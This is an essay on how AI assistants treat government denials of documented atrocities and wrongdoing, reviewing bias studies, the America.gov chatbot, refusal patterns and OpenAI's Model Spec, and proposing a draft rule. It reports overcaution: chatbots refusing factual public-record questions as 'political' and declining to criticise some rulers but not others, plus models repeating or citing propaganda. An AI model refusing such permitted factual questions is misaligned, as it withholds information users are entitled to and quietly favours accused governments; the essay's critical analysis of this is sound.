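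Lapa resisted Russian propaganda worst, even though it was tuned for Ukrainian. With detailed prompts in Russian, it gave the accurate positions an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for the original Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the accurate position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text included more Russian-language arguments against these narratives, but that is a guess. With only one or two models tuned for each language, all built on Gemma, we can't conclude that Ukrainian tuning generally weakens resistance to Russian propaganda.

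The models did better on atrocities. Lapa gave the accurate position on Bucha at least 60% in every language. The researchers attribute this to the extensive forensic evidence, which seems plausible. Still, 60% is far too low for killings that investigators have documented so thoroughly, and a reader who saw it would think the question was nearly open.

The percentages may be unreliable. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct nation was significantly stronger, but gave that view 35%. A more casual Russian prompt produced 75%. Developers who want an assistant to report how likely an allegation is should check that its number agrees with its explanation.

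### The developer's home country

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found only modest support for the idea that models favour the government of the country they come from. In March 2025 they had GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six world leaders on a five-point scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially when the questions were in simplified Chinese. But it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still, and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the others did.

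The researchers then told GPT-4o and DeepSeek to adopt a given opinion of a leader and asked how far they agreed with false statements about him. The more favourable the opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as one about Vladimir Putin riding bears. GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods changed much less. A false denial of wrongdoing also makes a government look better, so a model that favoured that government might accept the denial more readily. But the researchers had assigned the opinions, and the models may only have been playing a role. Favourable ratings also differ from refusals to criticise leaders, which can come from rules that a developer adds deliberately.

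### What assistants cite

An assistant with web search can look for evidence missing from its training text, but it can also find propaganda. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims in the second half of 2025. Twenty were about the war in Ukraine, including the claim that Ukraine stages evidence of Russian atrocities. Claiming that evidence was staged is a common form of denial, and Syria and Russia did the same about Douma. The researchers wrote some prompts as a fact-checker would and others as someone who already believed the claim.

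In answers about the war, 4.6% of GPT-4o's rated citations went to unreliable sources, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5, 1.9% for Qwen Chat and 1.5% for Perplexity. Together, the four assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times on this topic, and roughly three-quarters of those citations led to Russian propaganda outlets. The OpenAI models were slightly more likely to cite unreliable sources when the prompt was written from a believer's point of view. Qwen Chat seldom cited an unreliable source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer depended on that source.

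These figures show which sources the assistants cited, not what they concluded. An assistant may cite a propaganda site to refute it, and the study did not report how often the assistants accepted the claim about staged evidence. The researchers also classed government websites as credible, which is sensible for health advice but means an assistant could have scored well by citing a ministry's false denial.

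### How close the experiments come to a denial

None of these experiments measures how much a government's denial changes a model's answer when the model is also given an investigator's evidence. The table lists the models and what each study put in conflict.

| Study | Models | What was in conflict | Denial against documented evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | 13 from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families | Invented facts from invented sources | No, source labels only |
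| Li and colleagues | 27 from three families | A user, a document and the model's own knowledge | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Twelve from six providers | Competing items from named sources | No, source labels and content |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 13, including GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 | A news outlet's figure and the model's own answer | No, source labels and accuracy |
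| Ortu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 3 mini, Mistral 7B | Mainstream and distorted history | Partly, but from memory |
| Kamińska and Klynina | Gemma 3 12B, Lapa, MamayLM, Saiga | Russian narratives and accurate positions | Partly, for Bucha, but from memory |
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral | Opinions of leaders and falsehoods about them | No |
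| Vykopal and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity, Qwen Chat | False claims and web pages | No, propaganda and citation quality |

Testing models from memory is an important limitation, because a model that answers correctly about Bucha may only be repeating the conclusion that most of its training text reached. For an attack last week, it would have no such conclusion to repeat and would have to weigh the denial against whatever evidence it found by searching.

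### Newer models

Most of the models in the table are old by the standards of December 2026, and the repetition results come only from open models that were already behind the best commercial ones. More recent checks suggest that the wider problem persists. In July 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots still citing Russian propaganda from an EU-sanctioned outlet. A month later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims about wars and other subjects, both before and after it had published articles about them. Both checks concern propaganda and false stories in general, so they don't show how current models treat a ministry's denial.

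Step-by-step reasoning may help models weigh sources better. In the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes switched on its own to a slower mode that reasons before answering. In those conversations, 0.4% of its rated citations went to unreliable sources, compared with 2.2% in the rest. The model chose when to switch, and did so in only about a tenth of conversations, so easier questions or better search results may explain part of the difference. A model that works through its sources one by one might also notice that forty articles quote the same spokesman, but Schuster and colleagues did not test step-by-step reasoning. However, the gains that Ashkinaze and colleagues found in newer models were in recognising false claims, not in weighing sources. Recognising a false claim depends largely on already knowing the answer, which is seldom possible when a government denies a recent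 event.

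## The US government's chatbot and other pressure from states

Training is only one influence on how an AI assistant treats an official denial. Whoever runs the assistant also writes its instructions, chooses the sources it can search and decides which subjects it should avoid. The US government launched its own assistant in September 2026, and within hours the assistant was contradicting the president.

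### America.gov, day by day

Donald Trump presented America.gov at an event in Washington on 29 September. The site's chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and is supposed to answer from official government sources. Trump also signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026).

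When users asked who had won the 2020 election, the chatbot at first replied that Joe Biden had. It cited the National Archives, which records 306 electoral votes for Biden and 232 for Trump, as Katz (2026) notes in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*. Associated Press reporters got similarly direct answers about climate change and the constitutional ban on electing a president three times. But while Trump was still speaking, the chatbot began telling them it couldn't answer "political questions", as Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. It gave the same reply when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony, both matters of public record.

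The refusals were temporary and did not affect everyone. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the journalist Legum (2026) describes asking the chatbot about Trump's claim that grocery prices had fallen a long way. It contradicted the claim in the morning, refused to discuss it in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening. That afternoon Marc Elias, a lawyer who has often opposed Trump in election cases, got answers about elections that he considered truthful and published them in Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies*.

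CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, published a list of Trump's claims that the chatbot had contradicted, including claims about investment and South Korea's payments for American troops. When he asked the White House about this, an unnamed official replied that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate federal information. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) also quotes the official as saying that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election".

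The chatbot's answers were even less consistent on Wednesday. Dale found that it now refused to answer questions it had answered the day before, including whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Yet when the news agency AFP asked nearly the same question about inflation that day, the chatbot gave a flat "No", backed by official price data. It refused to answer AFP's question about election fraud, as The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports.

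Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that at about 9.15 that morning the chatbot refused to answer when she asked who won the 2020 election, what happened at the Capitol on 6 January 2021, or where Barack Obama was born. One of her colleagues in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. By late afternoon Lotz was getting the original answers again. About a week after the launch, *Trump's truth betrayed by White House chatbot* (2026), a column in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, still described the chatbot as a fact-checker that Trump had unleashed against himself.

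### What is known about the change

*Fortune* blames the White House for the refusals in its headline on Weissert's report, but the article shows only that the answers changed. The White House neither confirmed nor denied changing anything. The General Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the site, did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about its guardrails, and the chatbot would not reveal its instructions.

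David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. Each fits some of the evidence.

| Possible cause | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Staff changed the instructions or added a filter | Refusals on many subjects that began during the launch event | Why other users still got answers, and why the answers came back |
| Some questions are close to the limit of what the model treats as too political | Different results for different wordings, or for the same wording | Why so many subjects changed together for one user |
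| Gemini and Grok handle politics differently | Different results for different users on the same morning | Why either would refuse a question about grocery prices |
| The site reuses saved answers for up to two hours | Old answers that persisted after a change | What the change was |

Chance alone is a poor explanation for what Dale saw. Suppose he repeated six questions that the chatbot had answered on Tuesday, and each had an independent, even chance of a refusal on Wednesday. The probability of six refusals would be 1 in 64. Something probably affected many of his questions at once, though it could have been a switch from one model to the other.

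Google's model also had a history of such refusals. In 2024 Gemini would not say who had won the 2020 US presidential election, and Google said it avoided election results worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots*. That policy could explain why the chatbot was silent about Biden, but it is unlikely to explain why it was also silent about groceries.

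The timing makes a deliberate change on the first day more likely than not, but its purpose would still be uncertain. Staff may have wanted to protect the president, or to keep people from using a tool for finding government services for political amusement. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that the guardrails might be fitting the answers to what the president or his party wants, but that the refusals might also be due to chance. If a user asks whether the White House censored its chatbot, an assistant should say that the chatbot stopped answering some questions for some users, that the White House has not explained why, and that political interference is a plausible inference.

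### When the accused keeps the official record

The chatbot could contradict Trump because the federal government keeps records that he doesn't write. Statisticians measure prices, and archivists hold the certificates of electoral votes. None of the questions in these accounts was about an unlawful killing or a secret arms shipment. In such cases, the accused department often writes most of the official record.

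If America.gov had existed on 5 September 2021, a week after the Kabul drone strike, its official sources would have been mainly Central Command's statements and General Milley's briefing. A chatbot that summarised them faithfully would have described a "righteous strike" on an ISIS facilitator, even without instructions to protect the Pentagon. The *New York Times* investigation, published five days later, would have been outside its permitted sources until the Pentagon conceded the mistake.

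Other assistants may soon find answers from America.gov in their search results and will need to decide how much weight to give them. No official had approved the chatbot's statement about Biden, so it was not a statement against interest, although Senator Adam Schiff joked that it was "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". An automated denial would not be a new official denial either. In both cases, an assistant should find the record or statement that the chatbot drew on and count it only once as evidence.

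### Whom the assistant works for

People can reasonably take an answer on America.gov as the government's own. If the government denies an allegation, the chatbot should report the denial accurately as the government's position, not as a finding. It should also say that it uses only official sources, and point to any that contradict the denial, such as an inspector general's report. A government's own assistant probably won't weigh Amnesty International's evidence against the defence department's. If a subject is off limits, the chatbot should say so plainly. It shouldn't call a criminal conviction a "political question", because that suggests the facts are a matter of opinion.

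This obligation will matter more if people have to use the site. Lotz reports that a version planned for early 2027 will let them complete forms and applications, such as those to enrol in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Many of them will then have an official chatbot open when they wonder about something in the news.

A government can also buy a model for its own staff. The US government runs USAi.gov, a platform closed to the public where agencies test and adopt AI tools. A buyer can fairly limit what such an assistant works on and keep secrets out of it. But a diplomat who asks whether an ally is arming a militia needs an accurate answer at least as much as a member of the public does, even when the ally and the diplomat's own government both deny it. Officials who believe their government's false denials will make worse decisions. Officials can also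 be unsure of a true denial, as Saddam Hussein's ministers were when he denied having weapons of mass destruction.

An assistant offered to the general public does not work for any government. It should give the user the evidence, the denial and an estimate of what probably happened, whichever government is accused. OpenAI, for example, has committed not to compromise objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

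One model can serve in all of these roles. A federal nutrition website sent visitors to Grok, and Government Executive (2026) quoted the defence that this was "the publicly available version of Grok, which is also an approved government tool". A visitor could easily mistake a commercial chatbot's answer for official advice. When a government denies an allegation, the safest arrangement is for the assistant to give the same facts in every setting and for the operator to disclose any limits on what the assistant will discuss.

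A chatbot can contradict its owner. Harwell (2025) reported in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* that in August 2025 the AI search tool on Truth Social, Trump's own social network, also told users that the 2020 election had not been stolen. It described his family's cryptocurrency investments as a potential conflict of interest. An operator who wants different answers has to intervene, and may find it easier to make a model refuse a question than argue consistently for a falsehood.

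### Refusing to criticise leaders

Refusals can also favour governments that have no part in running the assistant. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tang (2026) describes it in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The researchers gave the models seven prompts in English, as a user based in Australia, including requests for a pamphlet criticising the authorities, a limerick, and reasons to join a protest.

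The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the law restricts or punishes such criticism. Anthropic's Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Tang gives no refusal rates, so it is unclear how large the gap was or which company's models were worst. The companies had not replied to the Associated Press when it published the story.

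The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training text, or companies might have weighed the legal risks. Caution about Thailand makes some sense for a user in Bangkok, where insulting the king can lead to years in prison, but much less for a user in Brisbane, whom Thai law would seldom reach.

If a model applied the same caution to factual questions and refused to answer them, an accused state would benefit without having to persuade anyone, even though the model never repeated its denial. Suppose a user thinks an allegation is 50% likely, and a fair summary of the evidence would raise that to 90%. With the earlier illustrative figures, hearing only the denial would lower it to about 48%. A refusal would leave it at 50%, which is almost as far from 90%.

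Uneven refusals do more harm. A user who gets full answers about American abuses and none about Saudi ones may conclude that the United States has the worse record. Open governments already have more of their wrongdoing exposed, and a model that refuses to discuss abuses by closed ones would add to that bias.

The pattern may not extend to factual questions, because the Board's prompts mostly asked for persuasion or mockery. A model might decline to write a pamphlet against the Saudi crown prince and still tell a user that US intelligence concluded he had approved the operation against Jamal Khashoggi. Developers should test both requests, because refusing to describe the intelligence assessment keeps information from the user, which is a different restriction from refusing to help them express a view.

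Refusing to answer about any country is fairer than refusing about only some, but it doesn't remove the problem. Google's 2024 policy on election results did not single out any government, and caution was understandable because Microsoft's Copilot had already spread false information about elections. But when an assistant won't state a certified result, it helps a losing candidate who denies the loss and does nothing for the winner.

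### Rules on what models may say

Governments also set rules for models that others build. A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments that the user neither asked for nor can readily see. The order's stated reason is that ideological agendas, especially about diversity, make answers less accurate. It applies only to federal purchases.

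In *America.gov Knew Biden Won. Then It Stopped Answering*, the blogger robcruise (2026) contrasted the chatbot's refusals with the administration's demand for truthful AI. The contrast is fair, since refusing to state an election result is hard to call truth-seeking.

How the order applies to denied allegations depends largely on what "reliable" means. If a ministry's bare denial counts as reliable information, then the information about every denied allegation is contradictory and the model has to hedge. If "reliable" means that somebody can check the information, the model can say that a strike killed civilians while noting that the Pentagon disputes it. The second reading fits the order's emphasis on accuracy much better. But the agency that buys the model also judges whether it complies, and if the agency ends the contract for noncompliance, the developer must pay the decommissioning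 costs. Even without being asked, a developer might soften an answer about the defence department simply because the department is a customer.

China's rules go much further. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Their stated aims are to protect national security and the public interest while helping the industry develop. The measures also prohibit false information and require companies to make their services' answers more accurate.

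These duties conflict when a documented allegation concerns the Chinese state. In 2022 the UN human rights office reported serious abuses in Xinjiang, a region of western China, and Beijing rejected the report. An accurate summary could harm the country's image, while an answer that only repeated the denial would mislead the user. Refusing to answer is easiest for a company, and the authorities expect some refusals. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. Companies therefore can't refuse every political question, and have to train models to discuss politics in terms that regulators accept.

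## OpenAI's Model Spec and what a rule on denials would say

Some AI developers publish a model specification, which describes how they want their models to behave and could include a rule on how an assistant should treat government denials. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its first Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision that put more emphasis on users' freedom to explore and debate ideas.

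The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has no specific instruction on official denials in its rules about truth and objectivity, but several general rules apply to them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, so some of the wording may have changed. The newest, from 18 August 2026, clarifies how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant because questions about atrocities often assume that the allegation is true ("Why did the army bomb the hospital?") or that the denial is ("Why did the UN invent the hospital attack?"), and an assistant has to weigh the denial before it can correct either premise.

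### What OpenAI asks of the assistant

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default. For factual questions, this means relying on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant ones fairly and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". When there is no valid opposing perspective, it should answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". In OpenAI's example, an assistant asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes, without first calling the question complex.

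The most relevant example about a government comes under a rule that no topic is off limits. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the approved answer describes the "protests and massacre" of 1989 and adds that China still censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and a tour guide's description of the square that leaves out the killings. It says that refusing to discuss an event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". But the example is about evasion, and the part of the approved answer that OpenAI prints doesn't include the Chinese government's own account of 1989, so it doesn't show how to report a denial.

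OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't determine how likely an allegation must be before the assistant states it plainly. That depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next. Suppose the five are worth 10, 7, 0, −5 and −20 points, and p is the probability that the allegation is true. Then the average values are

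plain statement = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

hedged statement = 7p − 5(1 − p) = 12p − 5

A plain statement is better than a hedged one if p is above 15/18, or about 83%, and a hedged statement is better than no answer if p is above about 42%. A bare denial, with the likelihood ratio of 0.91 used earlier, lowers a probability of 84% to just under 83%. It could therefore turn a plain statement into a hedged one only if p was no more than about a point above the 83% threshold.

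### Who can change the defaults

OpenAI gives every rule an authority level, which determines who can override it. A "developer" here is a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same standards to similar situations | Root | Nobody |
| Take an objective point of view | User | Developers and users |
| Do not lie or mislead by omission | User | Developers and users, but only explicitly |
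| No topic is off limits | Guideline | Developers and users, even implicitly through context |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Developers and users, even implicitly through context |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override. A user who merely sounds loyal to a government should therefore get the same facts as anyone else.

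Developers have a lot of freedom under the Model Spec. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and the model complies, although the user may not know about the instruction. A defence ministry could presumably build a chatbot that argues the ministry's side in the same way. Telling the chatbot to deceive people might violate OpenAI's usage policies, but the Model Spec's honesty default would not by itself stop the model from complying.

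ChatGPT users have more protection. OpenAI says third parties who customise ChatGPT must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. It has also pledged that localisation will not override any rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. This pledge doesn't cover the rule behind the Tiananmen example, which is only a guideline. The rules on honesty would still forbid a misleading answer about 1989, but a local version of ChatGPT that openly declined to discuss the subject might not break the pledge.

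### What the text leaves undecided

A government can be a reliable source on many subjects and still be an interested party when someone accuses it of wrongdoing. The Model Spec's passages on objectivity and uncertainty don't distinguish between these roles. In one example, OpenAI faults an answer that takes Paraguay's population from the 2022 national census, but only because the figure is probably out of date. An assistant that rightly trusted a government's census could also trust that government's statements about torture in its prisons, and still appear to be using reliable sources.

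The instruction to give attention in proportion to "acceptance and evidential support" combines two measures that can conflict. In early March 2003 many governments accepted that Iraq had banned weapons, but months of inspections had found no stockpile. Inside an accused country, the official account may be the most widely accepted one because the press can't print any other. OpenAI doesn't explain whose acceptance counts, or what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict.

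The rule against false neutrality applies only if there is no "valid opposing perspective". The assistant should present a balance of views if a one-line denial counts as such a perspective, and answer plainly if it doesn't. The text doesn't settle which, so two careful people could follow it and write very different answers about the same hospital bombing.

The Model Spec's closest example to a denial concerns an imaginary business deal. A user asks why Acme Company wants to buy XYZ Corporation. The Model Spec approves an answer that attributes the possible reasons to reports and adds that neither company has officially confirmed them. It rejects an answer that states the reasons as fact, and another that dismisses everything as speculation because Acme never gave a reason. An assistant can reasonably infer that it doesn't need an official's agreement before it answers. But nobody in the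 example has independent evidence. If an assistant wrote "there has been no official confirmation" about a well-documented massacre, it would imply that the accused have to confirm it.

### How editors handle denials

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy allows a negative allegation about a public figure if it is noteworthy, relevant and well documented. It adds: "If the subject has denied such allegations, their denial(s) should be reported too." In its example, several major newspapers report that a politician had an affair, which the politician denies. The biography should say that the politician was accused of the affair, not that it happened. The policy covers named ministers but not normally corporations or other legal persons, and it was not written with whole governments in mind.

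Some Wikipedia editors argue in an essay that articles need not include a denial if no reliable source has confirmed it or discussed its credibility. The essay is named after Mandy Rice-Davies, a witness at a 1963 trial in London, who replied "Well he would, wouldn't he?" when she heard that Lord Astor denied having had an affair with her.

Wikipedia's essay "Mandy Rice-Davies does not apply" answers that readers expect to see a denial if there was one, and may take its absence as a sign of guilt. A denial takes only a few words, and editors who worry about false balance can write more about the evidence. Neither essay is binding. In 2022 the policy itself told editors to report denials while avoiding false balance, but editors disputed the qualification about false balance, and it was gone from the text by May 2024.

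The case for including denials is stronger, even though Rice-Davies was right that they are predictable. When an innocent government would normally speak up, silence is much stronger evidence than a bare denial. If an answer omits the denial, a reader may wrongly assume that the government said nothing, which could mislead them more than the denial would.

Wikipedia's policy is less useful on what a denial may contain. If accused people publish their own denial, editors can use it as a source for the denial but not for its claims about others. This protects bystanders from smears, but applying it to governments would exclude the part of a denial that outsiders can most easily test. Syria's story about a rebel arms depot was a claim about others, and investigators learned a great deal by checking it.

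Reporters should "diligently seek subjects of news coverage to allow them to respond", according to the code of the US Society of Professional Journalists, which the same essay quotes. This is often called a right of reply. It gives the accused a chance to correct mistakes before publication, but it doesn't entitle them to equal space. An assistant usually can't contact a ministry while the user waits, so it has to rely on whatever reply the ministry has already published.

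### Four possible rules

The simplest rule would give both accounts equal space. Anyone could check whether an answer complied, and neither side could complain that it got less room. The result would often be about right on the first day, when nobody has tested either account, but after a thorough investigation it would be false balance. Evidence may take a year to collect, and a guilty government could dilute it with a denial that takes a minute to write. The rule would also give more space to a government that contradicted itself. If every account got an equal share, Syria's two incompatible stories about Khan Shaykhun would fill two-thirds of the answer.

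Calling a balance "false" does pick a winner, as some critics object, but equal space isn't neutral either, because it pushes readers towards 50% even when the evidence supports 95%. The number of words given to each side also doesn't show whether an answer is balanced. An assistant might spend half of an answer about Khan Shaykhun on the depot story, but if it explained that people fell ill hours before the supposed raid, readers would come away more confident that the denial was false.

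A developer could instead tell the assistant to defer to official or adjudicated findings. Courts and inspectors have often heard both sides and seen evidence that no chatbot can obtain, and the developer wouldn't need to form its own view. But a finding can take years, as in El-Masri's case, and a state can prevent one by blocking an investigator's mandate or refusing a court's jurisdiction. The rule would also be dangerous if "official" findings included the accused government's own inquiry.

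A rule to discount all denials would apply Rice-Davies's reply to every case. That is nearly right for bare denials, and it would stop governments from gaining credibility by repeating themselves. But the rule fails when a denial offers something to check, such as access for inspectors. An assistant that ignored such an offer would be badly overconfident. It would also believe accusers too easily, and would have dismissed Iraq's true denial in 2002 that it had weapons of mass destruction.

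The remaining option is to weigh each denial by what it adds to the evidence. This is the best of the four rules because it can treat a slogan and a set of flight records differently. It is also the hardest to apply, because a model has to judge which details matter, and bias toward certain sources may distort that judgment. Governments can exploit the rule by supplying details that look checkable, as the Saudi team apparently tried to do by sending a man out of the consulate in Khashoggi's clothes.

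| Rule | Khan Shaykhun, late 2017 | Al-Shifa factory, September 1998 | Kabul drone strike, 5 September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Treats a well-supported finding as open | Gives both accounts, which is about right | Gives both accounts, which is about right |
| Defer to findings | States that Syria was responsible | Repeats the US accusation, or has no answer | Repeats the Pentagon's account, or has no answer |
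| Discount denials | States that Syria was responsible | Ignores Sudan's correct statement that the factory made medicine | Reports the civilian deaths but ignores the claim about explosives |
| Weigh each denial | States that Syria was responsible and explains why the depot story fails | Doubts the accusation, partly because Sudan asked for an inquiry | Reports the civilian deaths and says that outsiders have not confirmed the explosives |

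### A draft clause

A clause based on the fourth rule could be short:

> When a government disputes an allegation, begin with the best-supported finding and say who made it. If nobody independent has investigated, say so, and attribute each account to the side that gave it. Report the denial once, including any specifics, however many officials or news outlets repeat it. Do not lower confidence in a finding because of a denial that offers nothing to check. If the denial offers evidence, access or a specific alternative account, say whether anyone independent has tested it, and adjust confidence accordingly. Apply the same test to every state, accused or accusing, including the developer's home country. Give the date of the latest evidence.

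The instruction not to lower confidence for a bare denial is a simplification. With a likelihood ratio of 0.91, following it produces an error of at most about two and a half percentage points. The error is larger for a government that often admits its abuses, about nine points in the earlier example of one that denies only 60% of true allegations. That error matters, but few governments have a long enough record of voluntary admissions to justify lowering confidence when they deny an allegation. A model asked to identify those governments might well rely on reputation instead, so the simpler instruction is probably safer.

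When an assistant weighs a denial by its checkable content, it shouldn't give extra weight for detail alone. If a government offers a detailed account that no one has tested, the assistant should mention it and perhaps give it a little weight. The denial should get more weight if the government promptly lets independent inspectors in, even before they report. If the inspectors then find that the account is wrong, the assistant should say that too.

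Treating states alike means applying the same test to each, even though the answers will often differ. OpenAI's root-level fairness rule supports this approach. In its example, two students, Mike and Maria, submit identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem and should get identical scores. An assistant should likewise give the same answer about two air forces that face identical evidence and issue identical denials.

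The rest of the clause would fit at the user level, alongside the rule on objectivity. A user could then still ask for the strongest case for the ministry's account, since OpenAI generally lets people request an argument for any side. A developer could also override the clause, which is a weakness if the developer is the ministry. Putting the whole clause at the root level would prevent the ministry from overriding it, but would also restrict novelists, debating coaches and historians who have good reasons to want only one side.

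### Three answers under the clause

OpenAI uses worked examples, usually with a good and a bad answer, to show how a rule applies in hard cases. An example about a denied allegation would be a useful addition. The three answers here use words such as "probably" instead of percentages because the Model Spec advises against numerical estimates of uncertainty unless asked.

The evidence about Khan Shaykhun is strong. Asked in December 2026 whether Syria carried out the sarin attack there, an assistant could answer:

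> Yes. Syrian government forces dropped a sarin bomb on the town on 4 April 2017, killing more than 90 people. Joint investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said in October that they were confident Syria was responsible. The sarin was most likely made with a chemical from Syria's stockpile. Assad's government denied using sarin, and its foreign minister said that an air raid at 11.30 a.m. had hit a rebel depot containing chemical weapons. But witnesses and video show that people were falling ill before 7 a.m. The investigators never visited the town, and Russia still cites this as a reason to reject their conclusion. But samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin. Since Assad fell, inspectors have found undeclared bombs of the type used in the attack, with the most recent finds reported in 2026.

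The denial takes up a good part of this answer because its details can be checked. If the foreign minister had only called the allegation a lie, half a sentence would have been enough.

The crown prince's role in Khashoggi's murder is a middling case. Asked in December 2026 whether he ordered it, an assistant could answer:

> He probably approved an operation against Khashoggi, but nobody has published an order from him. In an assessment released in 2021, US intelligence agencies judged that he had approved a plan to capture or kill Khashoggi. They relied largely on his control of the security services and the involvement of his own guards and a close adviser. He may have approved a kidnapping rather than a murder. He denies ordering the killing or knowing about it in advance. A UN investigator found credible evidence in 2019 that justified investigating him further, but did not conclude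 that he had ordered the killing. In November 2025 President Trump said that the prince "knew nothing about it", without offering evidence. I don't know of any later official finding.

The answer uses "probably" because the evidence has gaps, and the word would be right even if the prince had never commented. His denial is no reason to weaken it to "possibly". The answer treats Trump's remark the same way, because neither man offered anything to check.

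For a day-old allegation, there may be no finding to begin with. On 30 August 2021, a user might have asked whether the previous day's American drone strike in Kabul had killed civilians:

> It may have, but I don't know of any independent investigation yet. The US military says the strike stopped an imminent attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. It first said it had no indications of civilian casualties, but later the same day said it knew of reports of them and that explosives in the car might have caused some. Outsiders have not confirmed that the car contained explosives. Footage from the area, interviews with the driver's family and colleagues, or an examination of the wreckage could help settle this. This answer reflects what was public on 30 August and could change quickly.

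An assistant that trusted official sources might have reported the explosives as fact, while one that discounted denials might have said the military was lying, which nobody could have known that day. The cautious answer would have contained nothing false, though it would have needed updating twice in September, after the *New York Times* investigation and after the Pentagon's admission.

### Objections

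One objection is that the clause makes a private company the judge of states. OpenAI raises a related concern about its own power when it argues that training models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument doesn't apply directly to whether an aircraft dropped a bomb, which is a question of fact. But OpenAI still has no mandate from voters or a treaty to tell hundreds of millions of people which governments are lying.

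The clause reduces this problem by requiring the assistant to name whoever made the finding. Readers can then look up the report, and the government can dispute it with the investigators. But the model must still decide how to treat the denial when two investigations disagree or when nobody has investigated, and its developer influences that decision through training. The other rules also depend on the developer's judgement, whether it decides that a denial deserves equal space or that the model should refuse and give users no information. Publishing the rule at least lets outsiders criticise it.

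A developer might also fear lawsuits, bans or lost contracts. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the purposes of the Model Spec. Attributing a finding to a court or a UN body reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because repeating a defamatory claim can itself be grounds for a lawsuit in many jurisdictions, according to Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons. This is a good reason to be especially careful about naming officials, but a much weaker reason to be vague about whether a state's forces carried out an attack.

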